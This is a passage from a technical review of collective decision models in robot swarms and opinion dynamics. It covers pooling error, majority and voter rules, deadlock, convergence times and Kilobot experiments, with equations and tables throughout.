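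### The same question with sampled votes

All three regimes depend on the slope of P_α at unanimity, and that slope comes from the formula, whose shape at the two ends has no direct justification in how an agent samples votes. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation for agents that hear three random votes and follow the majority. The equation becomes

da/dt = 3x² − 2x³ − a,

with x the weighted share of A, as before. For small x the probability of adopting A is about 3x², because the agent has to hear at least two votes for A among three. It shrinks much faster than a does, so a handful of supporters of A always dies out in the mean-field model. Consensus on B is stable at every Q above zero, however much better A is. The regime in which A always wins does not exist.

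The tipping share comes from a quadratic equation. With c = 1 − Q, the weighted share at the balance point is the smaller solution of

2cx² − (2 + c)x + 1 − c = 0,

and a = Qx/(1 − cx) turns it back into a share of agents. The table compares the result with exact majority voting and with α = 0.62, the pooling error that gives the same probability as a three-vote majority when x is 0.3. The weighted voter model would have zeros throughout.

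| Quality ratio Q | Exact majority | Three-vote majority | α = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

At Q = 0.5, sampling three votes instead of hearing everyone cuts the predicted error rate from 33% to 12%. The claim that less careful agents can make a more reliable group therefore still holds when the rule changes. It also holds for larger samples. With five votes, the tipping share is 0.19 at Q = 0.5 and 0.44 at Q = 0.9, both between the values for three votes and for exact majority.

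A large group with moderate pooling error can still settle on the worse option, B, from some starting splits. For an easy choice, the formula with α = 0.62 predicts no mistakes, but agents that sample three votes still get stuck on B if fewer than 12% of them start with A. For a hard choice, the formula is too pessimistic. Its curve is infinitely steep at an even split, so careful agents exaggerate small leads more than three-vote samplers do, and B keeps more of its starting advantage.

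The distinction matters little in practice for very easy choices, because B would rarely win from a random start even though it is stable in the equation. The three-vote tipping share is about Q²/3 for such choices, and at Q = 0.1 it is 0.4%, or about two agents in a group of 500.

Whether a small minority can spread depends on how often an agent adopts an opinion after hearing just one vote for it. Suppose each agent copies a single vote on a fraction m of its turns and follows the majority of three votes on the others. The slope at unanimity is then m, so consensus on B becomes unstable once m exceeds Q. At Q = 0.5, agents would have to copy a single vote on more than half of their turns. Agents that always sample at least three votes can never meet the condition m > Q. This condition parallels α > Q, because α is the slope of P_α at unanimity.

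Valentini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without using the formula for pooling error. In their mean-field model of the Kilobots, each robot applies the majority rule to a fixed number of opinions, including its own. Consensus on A and consensus on B are both stable, and the border between them rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of opinions counted. A larger neighbourhood sped up the decision but made the better site less likely to win if it started with little support. Groups of even size did worse than the trend because a robot that sees a tie keeps its opinion, which tends to favour whichever option is already ahead. They also warned that chance could carry even a swarm that started evenly split across the border.

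### Thresholds proved for biased majority agents

A mean-field tipping share is a prediction about infinitely large groups, but Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy proved that a closely related threshold governs large finite ones. In their model, agents on a complete graph have opinion 0 or opinion 1, and 1 is the better option. When given the chance to update, an agent with opinion 0 does so with probability q₀, and an agent with opinion 1 does so with a smaller probability q₁. Quality thus affects how often agents reconsider, whereas in the model of Reina and colleagues it affects how often they vote.

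On an update, an agent samples 2K others and adopts the majority opinion among them and itself. With K = 1 it changes its mind only if both sampled agents disagree with it. If a is the share that holds the better opinion, agents switch to it at rate q₀(1 − a)a² and away from it at rate q₁a(1 − a)². The two rates balance at

a = q₁ / (q₀ + q₁).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proved that the probability of consensus on the better option approaches 1 if the starting share is above this threshold and 0 if it is below, in both cases exponentially fast as the group grows. A similar threshold exists for larger samples, but its equation has to be solved numerically. In simulations with q₀ = 1 and q₁ = 0.6, where the threshold is 0.375, the probability of success changed more abruptly at that share as the number of agents increased. With voter-model updates there was no threshold, and the better option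 won from any fixed starting share in large groups.

The formula has the same form as the tie Q/(1 + Q) for exact majority voting, with q₁/q₀ in place of Q. The resemblance is partly accidental, because it disappears when the sample size changes. As the sample grows, the threshold of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rises towards one half, passing 0.41 at four sampled agents in the example above. Agents that hear everyone would follow the initial majority regardless of quality, because reconsidering more often makes no difference if the majority always gives the same answer. With weighted votes, A keeps some advantage even when agents hear everyone.

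Where quality enters the model also matters for small samples. If agents count their own opinion and two sampled votes weighted by quality, the balance condition is a/(1 − a) = Q². In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, it is a/(1 − a) = q₁/q₀. With Q and q₁/q₀ both at 0.6, the tipping shares are 0.26 and 0.375, respectively. Weighting the votes has more effect because it applies to each of the two votes an agent needs to switch, while a difference in update frequency applies once per turn. The theorem therefore confirms that majority rules have a sharp tipping share in large groups, but its numerical values do not apply to the model with pooling error.

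*Biased Consensus Dynamics on Regular Expander Graphs* (Deb and Mukhopadhyay, 2023) extended the result from the complete graph to networks in which every agent has the same degree and no large part is poorly connected to the rest. All agents update in the same round. The group reaches consensus on the better option with high probability if that option's initial share of supporters exceeds q₁/(q₀ + q₁) by a margin that depends on how well connected the network is. Under the voter rule, a number of initial supporters proportional to the logarithm of the group size is enough. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary rearranges the opinions among the agents after every round without changing how many agents hold each.

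A stronger kind of bias can remove the threshold altogether. Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Phase Transitions in Biased Opinion Dynamics with 2-choices Rule*, studied agents that adopt the better option outright with probability s on each turn, whatever anyone else holds. Otherwise they follow the majority of two sampled agents and themselves. The mean-field equation is

da/dt = s + (1 − s)(3a² − 2a³) − a,

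and it has a mixed balance point only if s is at most 1/9. Above that value the group agrees on the better option quickly from any start, even if nobody holds it at first. Below it, a group with too few initial supporters remains mostly on the worse option for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

Cruciani and colleagues also found the value 1/9 in their work on an adversary that makes agents adopt B. The two results agree because counting an agent's own opinion as the third vote does not change the average over a complete graph, and the models otherwise differ only in which option the outside influence favours.

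Mukhopadhyay's threshold for the starting share is slightly higher than the tipping share in the mean-field equation because he defines it by the average time to consensus. A group that starts just above the tipping share usually succeeds quickly, but it has a very small chance of falling back and staying trapped for an exponentially long time. Those rare runs last long enough to dominate the average.

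Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues (2025), in *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases*, found the same contrast between one vote and several. Their agents all start with an old opinion and adopt a new one only if two sampled neighbours both appear to hold it. An outside influence makes each neighbour appear to hold the new opinion with probability p. On a complete graph, the share y of the group holding the new opinion changes at rate (p + (1 − p)y)² − y. If p is below one half, the new opinion stops spreading at a share of (p/(1 − p))², which is 18% of the group at p = 0.3. If agents sample only one neighbour, the rate is p(1 − y), and the new opinion takes over at any positive p. Capannoli and colleagues proved that the threshold in p also exists on large random networks with one-way links, where its value depends on how many links each agent has.

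## Deadlock: lasting disagreement and what produces it

In the model of Capannoli and colleagues, a new opinion can stall at a fixed share of the group. Groups with a pooling error above 1/Q also stay divided. Reina and colleagues identify deadlock by a simulation's cut-off time. Under a stricter definition, a group is deadlocked if its expected time to consensus is infinite or grows exponentially with the number of agents N. If the time grows only in proportion to N or to a power of N, the group is slow but not deadlocked.

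### Mixtures, frozen patterns and slow agreement

In a stable mixture, agents keep switching opinions, but the share holding A fluctuates around a fixed value. When the share moves away from that value by chance, later updates tend to bring it back.

In a frozen pattern, nobody changes opinion, because every agent already agrees with the majority of its neighbours. This can happen when two groups of five agents, each fully connected internally, are joined by a single link, and one group holds A while the other holds B. Under the exact majority rule with Q = 0.9, the B agent at the end of the link hears one vote for A against 3.6 for B, so it keeps its opinion, and so does everyone else. *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017) uses the same reasoning to show that a network with c such communities has at least 2^c stable arrangements, since each community can agree on either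 opinion.

Frozen patterns require a pooling error of exactly zero. If α is positive, an agent with even one dissenting neighbour may adopt that neighbour's opinion. At α = 0.5, the B agent at the end of the link switches on 12% of its turns. Any connected network that contains both opinions has at least one link between an A agent and a B agent, so some agent can always switch. The pattern may still last a long time if the communities are large, because the other members of an agent's community make it likely to switch back.

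Some patterns of disagreement that seem frozen keep changing. *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks* examines a majority rule with equally good options on random networks, where the group often fails to agree. When it fails, it moves endlessly among arrangements with the same number of links between disagreeing agents. *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* (2011) argues against speaking of a "consensus time" for such networks, since the process can end without consensus.

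In slow agreement, nothing keeps the shares fixed, as in the voter model with equally good options. *Neighborhood approximations for non-linear voter models* (Schweitzer and Behera, 2016) describes large blocks of agreeing agents that dominate for some time but slowly change. A single snapshot of these blocks could be mistaken for a frozen pattern, as could a snapshot of blocks on a ring network.

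Restarting the group from a different split helps distinguish these three cases. A stable mixture returns to the same shares, a frozen pattern roughly keeps its new starting shares, and a slow group drifts in either direction.

### Why a high pooling error keeps a group divided

When α exceeds 1/Q, a small minority of dissenters grows when the group is near either consensus, and the mean-field equation has one balance point between the two, where both opinions persist. Take Q = 0.9 and α = 1.5. If the initial rate of change held throughout the first sweep, support for A would fall by 3.0 percentage points in a group that starts at 90% and rise by 8.8 points in one that starts at 20%. Both groups move towards the balance point, where 51% hold A.

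Agents at this pooling error respond too weakly to a lead. If 90% of the group holds A, A gets 91% of the votes, but an agent adopts A with only 87% probability. Updates therefore shrink the majority until A's share equals the probability of adopting A.

The better option loses most of its advantage just above the boundary, which is 1.11 for Q = 0.9:

| Pooling error α (Q = 0.9) | Share holding A in the mixture |
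|---|---|
| 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

Agents with α = 3 settle at about 53% for A even when A is twice as good as B, so an observer could easily conclude from the near-even split that the options were equally good.

### How long a finite group stays divided

A finite group eventually reaches consensus and then stays there, although the mean-field equation predicts that the mixture lasts forever. From any mixed state, some sequence of updates, however unlikely, converts every supporter of one option, and the group gets another chance at such a sequence every few sweeps.

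The expected wait follows from a birth-and-death process, in which the number n of agents holding A rises or falls by one at a time. Suppose the options are equally good and α = 2. When A's share a is below one half, an agent adopts A with probability 2a(1 − a), and a gain for A is more likely than a loss by the factor

r(a) = 2(1 − a)² / ((1 − a)² + a²).

This factor is 1 at an even split and approaches 2 as A nears extinction. To lose all its supporters, A has to make N/2 net steps downwards against these odds. Multiplying the factors along the way gives a wait that grows as e^(sN), where

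s = ∫ ln r(a) da from 0 to 1/2 = (3/2) ln 2 − π/4 ≈ 0.254.

Each additional agent therefore lengthens the wait by about 29% in a large group.

Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, give an exact solution for the full waiting time. If t_n is the expected time to fall from n supporters to n − 1, λ_n the number of gains per sweep and μ_n the number of losses, then

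t_n = 1/μ_n + (λ_n/μ_n) t_(n+1).

From an even split, 20 agents take about 125 sweeps on average for either option to win. The average is about 3 × 10¹⁰ sweeps for 100 agents and on the order of 10⁵⁴ for 500, so in practice a group of 500 never leaves the mixture.

The exponent depends strongly on the pooling error:

| Pooling error α (Q = 1) | Exponent s per agent | Exponent for 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
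| 1.01 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.039 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.157 | 78 |
| 2 | 0.254 | 127 |

As α increases without limit, s approaches ln 2, the value for agents that toss coins. Such agents agree only if all N coins match, which takes about 2^N attempts.

At α = 1.01, the mixture is an attractor in the mean-field equation, but it barely keeps 500 agents near it. The agents behave much like a group under the voter model, and the two cannot be told apart in a simulation that stops early. Further above the boundary, the deadlocks that Reina and colleagues found are genuine. None of their runs reached consensus in the corner of their map where α and Q are both high.

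Exponential waits for consensus also occur in models that don't use the pooling-error formula. *Ordering dynamics of nonlinear voter models* (Ramirez, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which agents adopt an opinion at a rate proportional to the q-th power of its share. Values of q below 1 favour the minority, as high pooling error does. In simulations of 200 agents at q = 0.9, the shares stayed near one half until a sudden fluctuation carried the group to consensus. The wait grew exponentially with the number of agents for q below 1, but only logarithmically for q above 1.

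Ramirez and colleagues estimated the exponent by treating the agents' discrete changes as continuous random motion with constant noise. At q = 0.9 their formula gives 0.061 per agent, while the birth-and-death argument gives (1 − q) ln 2, or 0.069. For 200 agents, this difference alone changes the wait by a factor of about five. Doering and colleagues warn that such continuous approximations can fail badly for rare events. In one of their examples, an epidemic among 1,000 individuals, the approximate time to extinction was too short by a factor of about ten million.

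### Deadlock among agents that count correctly

Agents can also deadlock without any pooling error if they hear an unrepresentative set of opinions. In *Lack of consensus in social systems*, Benczik, Benczik and colleagues (2007) studied agents that choose between equally good options by following the exact majority of their contacts. The contacts change continually, and two agents are in contact with probability p if they have the same opinion and 1 − p if they have different opinions.

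With p = 0.3, agents mostly hear their opponents. If A's share is between 30% and 70%, supporters of each opinion hear a majority for the other. Almost every agent that updates therefore switches, which drives the group to a stable, even split. With p = 0.7, agents mostly hear their allies. In the same range, supporters of each opinion hear a majority for their own, so the same rule leaves the shares where they started.

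In a finite group, random fluctuations eventually end both, but Benczik and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with N. They estimated that 1,000 agents with p = 0.3 might need 10³⁶ changes of opinion to reach consensus.

*Divergence and Consensus in Majority Rule* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2021) models a population split into two equally large classes. Three random individuals meet and adopt their majority opinion if they belong to the same class. If they come from both classes, they do so only with probability ε. When ε is below 1/9, the classes can settle on opposite opinions, and the time to leave that state and reach consensus grows exponentially with population size.

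Their simulations started with each class evenly split and ε at 0.03. The average time to consensus was 1,304 units of time with 40 individuals per class, 57,104 with 80 and 2,477,250 with 120. Few runs took close to the average time. With 80 per class, many runs ended after about 29 units, and most others took tens or hundreds of thousands, depending on whether the classes happened to polarise early on. An average time to consensus can therefore hide the fact that some groups deadlock while others with identical settings do not.

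### Information that does not come from the group

Agents may also update on something other than their peers' votes. A robot might sample the environment, receive a message that an attacker has altered, or listen to a zealot, an agent that never changes its opinion. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) models all three as "asocial" information, which an update uses with probability η. This information favours A with probability η_a and B with probability η_b = 1 − η_a.

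They compared two ways of responding to a vote. Under direct switching, the weighted voter model, an agent copies the vote at once. With b = 1 − a, its equation is

da/dt = (1 − η)(q_A − q_B)ab + η(η_a b − η_b a),

where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the options. If the qualities are equal, the first term disappears and the second becomes η(η_a − a). A's share then moves to η_a, however rare asocial updates are. When they favour neither option, the group settles at an even split for any η above zero.

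A difference in quality only partly breaks the deadlock. With qualities of 1 and 0.92 and unbiased asocial information, the equation gives A a final share of 77% at η = 0.05 and 58% at η = 0.2. Consensus is no longer permanent, because an agent can pick up an opinion that none of its peers holds.

The alternative, cross-inhibition, comes from honeybees, which use stop signals against bees that promote a rival nest site. An agent that receives a conflicting vote becomes uncommitted and stops voting. It then adopts the next opinion it hears, much like an agent under the undecided-state rule described earlier. With u as the uncommitted share, the equations are

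da/dt = (1 − η)a(q_A u − q_B b) + η(η_a u − η_b a),

db/dt = (1 − η)b(q_B u − q_A a) + η(η_b u − η_a b).

When both options have quality 1 and asocial information is unbiased, the group has a balanced state in which one third of the agents hold A, one third hold B and one third are uncommitted. A small lead for either option changes at the rate (1 − η)/3 − η/2, so it grows when η is below 0.4. At η = 0.1, the group ends with 94% on one option, 0.3% on the other and the rest uncommitted. With direct switching under the same conditions, the group ends evenly divided.

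Cross-inhibition breaks ties because supporters of the larger side make their opponents uncommitted faster than their opponents do the same to them. Uncommitted agents then mostly hear votes for the larger side, so its lead tends to grow. In the voter model with equal options, each side wins and loses supporters at the same rate, so a lead does not tend to grow.

d'Amore, Clementi and Natale (2020), in *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions*, prove a similar result for the undecided-state rule in large finite groups. In their model each message has three possible values (the two opinions and "undecided"), and noise turns it into each of the two wrong values with probability p. For p below 1/6, an evenly divided group reaches a large and long-lasting majority within a number of rounds proportional to log n. For p above 1/6, even a unanimous group loses its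 majority in a similar time.

### Simulated and physical Kilobots

Zakir and colleagues tested both mechanisms on swarms that had to choose between red and blue floor tiles. They simulated 100 Kilobots, running each setting 50 times for 110 simulated minutes. The more common colour was the better option, and robots that sampled the floor were more likely to pick it. With a quality ratio of 0.92, direct switching produced a stable majority only up to about η = 0.05. Cross-inhibition did so up to about η = 0.4 when conflicting asocial information made a robot uncommitted, and up to about 0.17 when it made the robot switch directly.

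Swarms using cross-inhibition were more united, but they sometimes settled on the worse option. Without asocial information, direct switching was usually more accurate. A moderate amount of asocial information could improve cross-inhibition by making the majority for the worse option unstable, but too much also weakened the majority for the better one.

The physical tests used 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square, with 25 robots starting on each colour. Zakir and colleagues tested both mechanisms at quality ratios of 0.66 and 0.92, with asocial information that was either unbiased or favoured the worse option 70% of the time. They ran each of the eight combinations three times. A run ended when 70% of the robots had supported one option for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The final shares followed the trends in the models and simulations, with small deviations near consensus that the researchers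 attribute mainly to robots getting stuck at the walls.

These runs show that cross-inhibition works on real robots, but they are weaker evidence that direct switching leads to a lasting deadlock. A robot spent about 100 seconds exploring and up to 40 seconds broadcasting between updates, so it updated only about nine times in 20 minutes. A swarm still divided at that point may have been slow rather than deadlocked. The equations and the longer simulations are better evidence of deadlock. Three runs per combination are also too few to measure how often a swarm chooses wrongly.

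### Group interactions as a tie-breaker

Cross-inhibition requires agents to discourage those who disagree with them. In *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025) looked for a way to break ties between two equally good options without cross-inhibition. In their model, committed agents recruit only uncommitted ones and occasionally give up their opinion spontaneously. Uncommitted agents sometimes adopt an option on their own.

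Recruitment happens in pairs, where one committed agent persuades an uncommitted one, or in groups of three, where two agents with the same opinion persuade the third. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares holding the options and x₀ is the uncommitted share, then

dx₁/dt = πx₀ − x₁ + (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₁²)x₀,

and similarly for x₂. Here π is the rate of spontaneous adoption, λ₁ the strength of pairwise recruitment and λ₂ the strength of group recruitment. Time is in units of the average time an agent keeps its opinion.

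With pairwise recruitment alone, each option gains recruits in proportion to its support. That preserves the ratio between the two, while spontaneous adoption adds equally to both and so erodes any lead. The group stays tied however large λ₁ is. Group recruitment grows with the square of support, so an option with twice as many supporters recruits four times as many agents this way. A small lead over an even split grows if

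λ₂ρ² > 4π,

where ρ is the total share of committed agents. At π = 0.05 and λ₂ = 1.5, this requires more than about 37% of the agents to be committed.

March-Pons and colleagues simulated 2,000 agents, each having 20 links and belonging to six three-person groups on average, and ran every setting 100 times. The results agreed well with the equations, though less well on sparser networks. A network built from high school contacts gave similar results. Group recruitment does not always break a tie. When λ₂ is large and λ₁ is small, both a tie and a clear majority can be stable, so the outcome depends on the starting state.

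### Would these remedies work against pooling error?

Neither Zakir and colleagues nor March-Pons and colleagues gave their agents pooling error, but its formula can be combined with cross-inhibition. Suppose an agent judges which option leads, with P again the probability that it decides on A. A committed agent becomes uncommitted if the judgement goes against its own opinion, and an uncommitted agent adopts the option it judges to be ahead. Then

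da/dt = uP − a(1 − P) and db/dt = u(1 − P) − bP.

Consensus on either option is now stable at every finite α. A few dissenters can still make others uncommitted, but they can win over only agents that are already uncommitted, and there are very few of those near consensus.

For equally good options, however, the even split also remains stable whenever α is above 1. The curve of P_α is flat there, so agents practically ignore a small lead. No rule that relies only on these judgements can amplify such a lead, however it combines them. Cross-inhibition helps only once one option is far enough ahead:

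| Pooling error α (Q = 1) | Share of committed agents needed to escape the tie |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50.05% |
| 1.2 | 51.6% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 77% |

In a group of 500, chance typically moves this share by about three percentage points. That is enough to break the tie quickly at α = 1.2 but not at α = 1.5. A difference in quality makes deadlock easier to escape. At Q = 0.9 and α = 1.5, ordinary updates leave the group at 51 to 49, but the equations with cross-inhibition take an evenly split group to consensus on A. At α = 2, these equations still leave the group almost evenly divided.

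Group interactions would help if they gave agents access to votes without the pooling error. If agents followed the majority of three randomly drawn votes on a fraction m of their turns and used P_α on the rest, the slope of the combined curve at an even split would be 1.5m for any α above 1. With equally good options, a small lead grows only if this slope exceeds 1, so agents would have to use the three-vote majority on more than two thirds of their turns. The group would then escape deadlock mainly because its agents avoided the pooling error on most turns. No one has yet simulated either combination, including on networks where agents hear only a few neighbours.

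## Convergence time and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

The convergence time is the time until all agents hold the same option. It can be counted in single updates or in sweeps, and in a group of 500 a sweep is 500 updates. A group that is not deadlocked will agree eventually, but it may take a few sweeps or several hundred. A run that never reaches consensus has no convergence time, so Reina and colleagues leave blank the part of their time map where none of their simulations reached consensus.

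For the Kilobots, which never became unanimous, the usual measure is the time until 90% of the swarm favours one site. This can differ greatly from the time to unanimity. In the mean-field equation for the weighted voter model with Q = 0.9, a group of 500 goes from an even split to 90% for A in 21 sweeps, but needs another 40 to reach a single dissenter.

### How long the last dissenters hold out

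From the earlier equation db/dt ≈ (αQ − 1)b, the share b that still holds B near the end decays exponentially at the rate 1 − αQ per sweep. It falls from a sizeable fraction of the group to a single agent, a share of 1/N, in about

ln N / (1 − αQ)

sweeps. The equation never reaches b = 0, so a share of 1/N serves as the finishing line. If the group is heading for the worse option, the same argument gives ln N / (1 − α/Q), provided α is below Q.

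| Pooling error α (Q = 0.9, N = 500) | Sweeps to agree on A | Sweeps to agree on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 33 | does not occur |
| 1 | 62 | does not occur |
| 1.1 | 621 | does not occur |

Wrong decisions take longer to reach than correct ones at every α between 0 and Q, because a few remaining supporters of the better option are harder to eliminate. At α = 0.8 they take more than twice as long.

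As α approaches 1/Q (1.11 here), the estimated convergence time grows without limit because the number of dissenters hardly falls. Above 1/Q, the group deadlocks and takes exponentially long to reach consensus.

These estimates ignore chance, which shortens the final stage because the last few dissenters can all switch well before their average number falls to one. For 500 agents that start evenly split at α = 1 and Q = 0.9, adding up the expected waits between changes of opinion gives an average of 45 sweeps instead of the estimated 62. At α = 0 the estimate is nearly exact. Each of the 250 supporters of B switches on its next turn, and the last of them gets a turn after 6.1 sweeps on average.

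Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proved that the average convergence time grows in proportion to ln N in their model, where supporters of the worse option reconsider more often. The result holds for both the voter rule and the majority of a sample, except when a majority-rule group starts exactly at its threshold. For the voter rule, they also estimated the convergence time from the mean-field equation, using 1/N as the end point. They caution that no general theory justifies this method, although it matched their simulations well. In those simulations, the worse option's supporters reconsidered twice as often, an advantage large enough to keep the correction for chance small. The correction is also small in the pooling-error model at α = 1 and Q = 0.5, at less than one sweep.

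Gast and colleagues tested mean-field predictions of averages over time under a majority rule in groups of different sizes. In their example, teams of three agents form at random and adopt their majority opinion, and 60% of the agents start with one of two equally good options. The mean-field curves stayed close to the average of 1,000 simulations with 160 agents but were far off with 32, because chance sometimes led the smaller group to choose the option that fewer agents held at the start. A mean-field convergence time describes a group that moves steadily towards one outcome, so it is not very informative when many runs reverse direction.

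### Equally good options

With Q = 1 and α = 1 the estimate breaks down altogether, since nothing pushes the group towards either option. Agreement then depends on random drift. For a group that starts with a share a holding A, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues quote the known result for the voter model on a complete graph,

N [−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)]

sweeps on average. From an even split this is N ln 2, or 347 sweeps for 500 agents.

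The difference grows with group size. With 5,000 agents, the voter model takes about 3,470 sweeps if the options are equally good, compared with an estimated 85 if Q is 0.9. In simulations of 100 agents, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that unbiased groups took longest to agree when they started from an even split, whereas biased groups always agreed sooner if the better option started with more support.

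Between these cases, the faster mechanism sets the convergence time. At Q = 0.99, the mean-field estimate for 500 agents is 621 sweeps, longer than drift alone would take. A calculation that includes both drift and A's small advantage gives about 250 sweeps from an even split. The formula ln N / (1 − αQ) is therefore useful only when N(1 − αQ) is much larger than 1.

### The 50,000-step cut-off

Reina and colleagues stopped their simulations after 50,000 time steps. How long that is depends on what counts as a step. In their appendix, they calculate the probability of each change of opinion by selecting one agent at a time, each with probability 1/N, which suggests that a step is a single update. Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024) use the same model in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* and say that one agent is selected at each time step. If the original simulations worked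 the same way, each of the 500 agents was selected only 100 times on average.

A limit of 100 sweeps is ample for most of the map. At α = 1 and Q = 0.9, hardly any run would still be undecided. Near α = 1 and Q = 1, however, it is too short. When the options are equally good and every starting number of supporters is equally likely, the probability that a voter-model group is still divided after t sweeps is

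e^(−2t/N).

After 100 sweeps, 67% of the runs are still undecided and would count as deadlocked, although every one of them would eventually have agreed. At Q = 0.99 the figure is still about 60%. If each step were a full sweep, almost no voter-model run would remain undecided at the cut-off.

Reina and colleagues write that deadlock does not occur at α = 1 or below. This is true of the model, but runs limited to 100 sweeps cannot confirm it when the options are nearly equal.

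The cut-off also distorts the average times, because they include only runs that finish. With equal options and random starts, the true average for the voter model is N/2, or 250 sweeps, but the runs that finish within 100 sweeps take only 47 on average. At Q = 0.9, where almost every run finishes, the average is about 44. The two settings would therefore look almost the same on a map of average times, even though the voter model takes more than five times as long.

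The time limit may also have affected the runs that started with 20% of the agents on A and Q at 0.9. It could explain some of the deviations near α = 1.11 that Reina and colleagues attributed to the group's finite size. Even in the equation, only about 86% of the group is on A after 100 sweeps at α = 1.1.

Longer runs would help show whether undecided groups are deadlocked or only slow. Doubling the limit to 200 sweeps would reduce the share of undecided voter-model runs at Q = 1 from 67% to 45%, whereas nearly every undecided run at α = 1.5 would remain undecided. Since drift takes a time proportional to N, the limit in sweeps should also grow with the group. Njougouo and colleagues allowed 400,000 steps for 1,000 agents, which is 400 sweeps. In their runs without zealots, at Q = 0.9 and from an even split, all 30 groups agreed on A at each of α = 0, 0.5 and 1. The complete-graph estimate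 for the slowest of these settings is 69 sweeps, well below their limit, although their agents were linked in an uneven network.

### What a slower decision buys

Reina and colleagues conclude that careful agents, those with a lower α, decide faster but make more mistakes, and that their decisions depend more on the starting shares. The accuracy a group gains by slowing down varies greatly across the range of α.

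For Q = 0.9 and uniformly random starts, raising α from 0 to 0.5 nearly doubles the convergence time and leaves the predicted error rate at 47%. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 11 sweeps and lowers the predicted error rate from 43% to zero. Raising it further to 1 almost doubles the time again, to 62 sweeps, and only improves protection against chance errors. At α = 0.95, a group of 500 settles on B in about 4% of random starts, compared with 2% for the voter model, but the estimated time is 43 sweeps. A designer who needs a fast decision would therefore choose a pooling error slightly above Q, if Q is known well enough to avoid falling below it.

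Under other starting conditions, there is hardly any trade-off. If 5,000 agents each choose their first opinion by coin toss, exact majority voting takes about 9 sweeps and picks the wrong option about once in 10,000 runs. The voter model is practically never wrong but takes about 85 sweeps. Slower convergence is worth accepting mainly when the worse option may start with a large lead.

A count of sweeps also leaves out how many votes an agent hears on each turn. An agent that follows the exact majority on a complete graph has to hear all 499 others, while a voter-model agent hears one. The table compares these two rules with a third, in which an agent follows the majority of three random votes. It uses the mean-field equation, starting from an even split and ending when one dissenter remains.

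| Rule (Q = 0.9, N = 500) | Sweeps | Votes heard per agent | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | 5.5 | about 2,800 | 0.47 |
| Three-vote majority | 8.8 | 26 | 0.42 |
| Voter model | 61 | 61 | none |

The three-vote majority is nearly as fast as the exact majority and uses about a hundredth of the votes. In the voter model, an agent copies only one vote per turn, but the decision takes so much longer that it uses more votes in total than the three-vote majority.

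### Majority rule and voter model in robot swarms

Valentini and colleagues designed their Kilobot experiments around this trade-off. They chose the majority rule in 2015 partly because the robots' batteries last only a few hours and the weighted voter model might take too long. They did not run the voter model on the robots, since enough repetitions for a reliable comparison would have been impractical, so they compared the two rules using each rule's mean-field equations.

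In the experiment, with two neighbours per robot, the majority rule was 1.61 times as fast as the voter model. This is close to the ratio in the pooling-error model, where the time at α = 1 divided by the time at α = 0 is 1/(1 − Q), or 2 for the Kilobots' Q of 0.5. Some difference is expected because each robot spent about six minutes exploring a site between decisions under either rule, and because three opinions are not an exact majority.

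For harder choices, the equations gave speed-ups of up to a thousandfold for the majority rule over the voter model, but small swarms could not achieve this. When two options are almost equal, chance brings 100 voter-model agents to agreement in about 69 sweeps, so a majority rule a thousand times faster would have to finish before most agents had taken a turn. Majority-rule decisions also slowed down when the swarm started near the border between the two outcomes, and in a narrow range there the voter model finished first.

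Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, confirmed the speed advantage in simulations of finite swarms. In the robot runs, the swarm reached 90% agreement after 55 to 69 minutes (with 95% confidence) when robots could count up to 25 opinions, and after 66 to 80 minutes when they could count up to five. The difference in growth between the two curves was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

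These runs support the claim that robots decide faster when they receive more opinions. They provide little evidence about accuracy, because every swarm ended with a large majority for the better site. This is expected when the choice is easy and the swarm starts evenly split, since the tipping share is then well below one half. The evidence that the majority rule makes more mistakes comes from the equations and simulations.

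### Unequal degrees and faster agreement

So far every agent has been able to hear every other. For the voter model with equally good options, Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, worked out what happens when agents have different numbers of neighbours. The average convergence time becomes

T = N (μ₁² / μ₂) [−ω ln ω − (1 − ω) ln(1 − ω)],

where μ₁ is the average degree, μ₂ is the average of the squared degree, and ω is the share of agents holding A when each agent counts in proportion to its degree. The formula assumes that the degrees of linked agents are unrelated.

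If all agents have the same degree, μ₁²/μ₂ is 1 and the convergence time is the same as on a complete graph. Otherwise the time is shorter by a factor of 1 + (σ/μ₁)², where σ is the standard deviation of the degrees. Suppose 450 of 500 agents have four links each and the other 50 have 64 each. The average degree is 10 and the average squared degree is 424. The group then agrees in about 82 sweeps from ω = 1/2, compared with 347 when all degrees are equal.

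Consensus is faster because a few agents with many links, called hubs, influence many agents with few links. The group therefore behaves like a smaller one with N μ₁²/μ₂ members, which *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) describes as a reduction in the effective number of independent voters. In the version of the model where agents push their opinions onto neighbours, consensus is slow because the many agents with few links are rarely chosen and seldom change their opinions.

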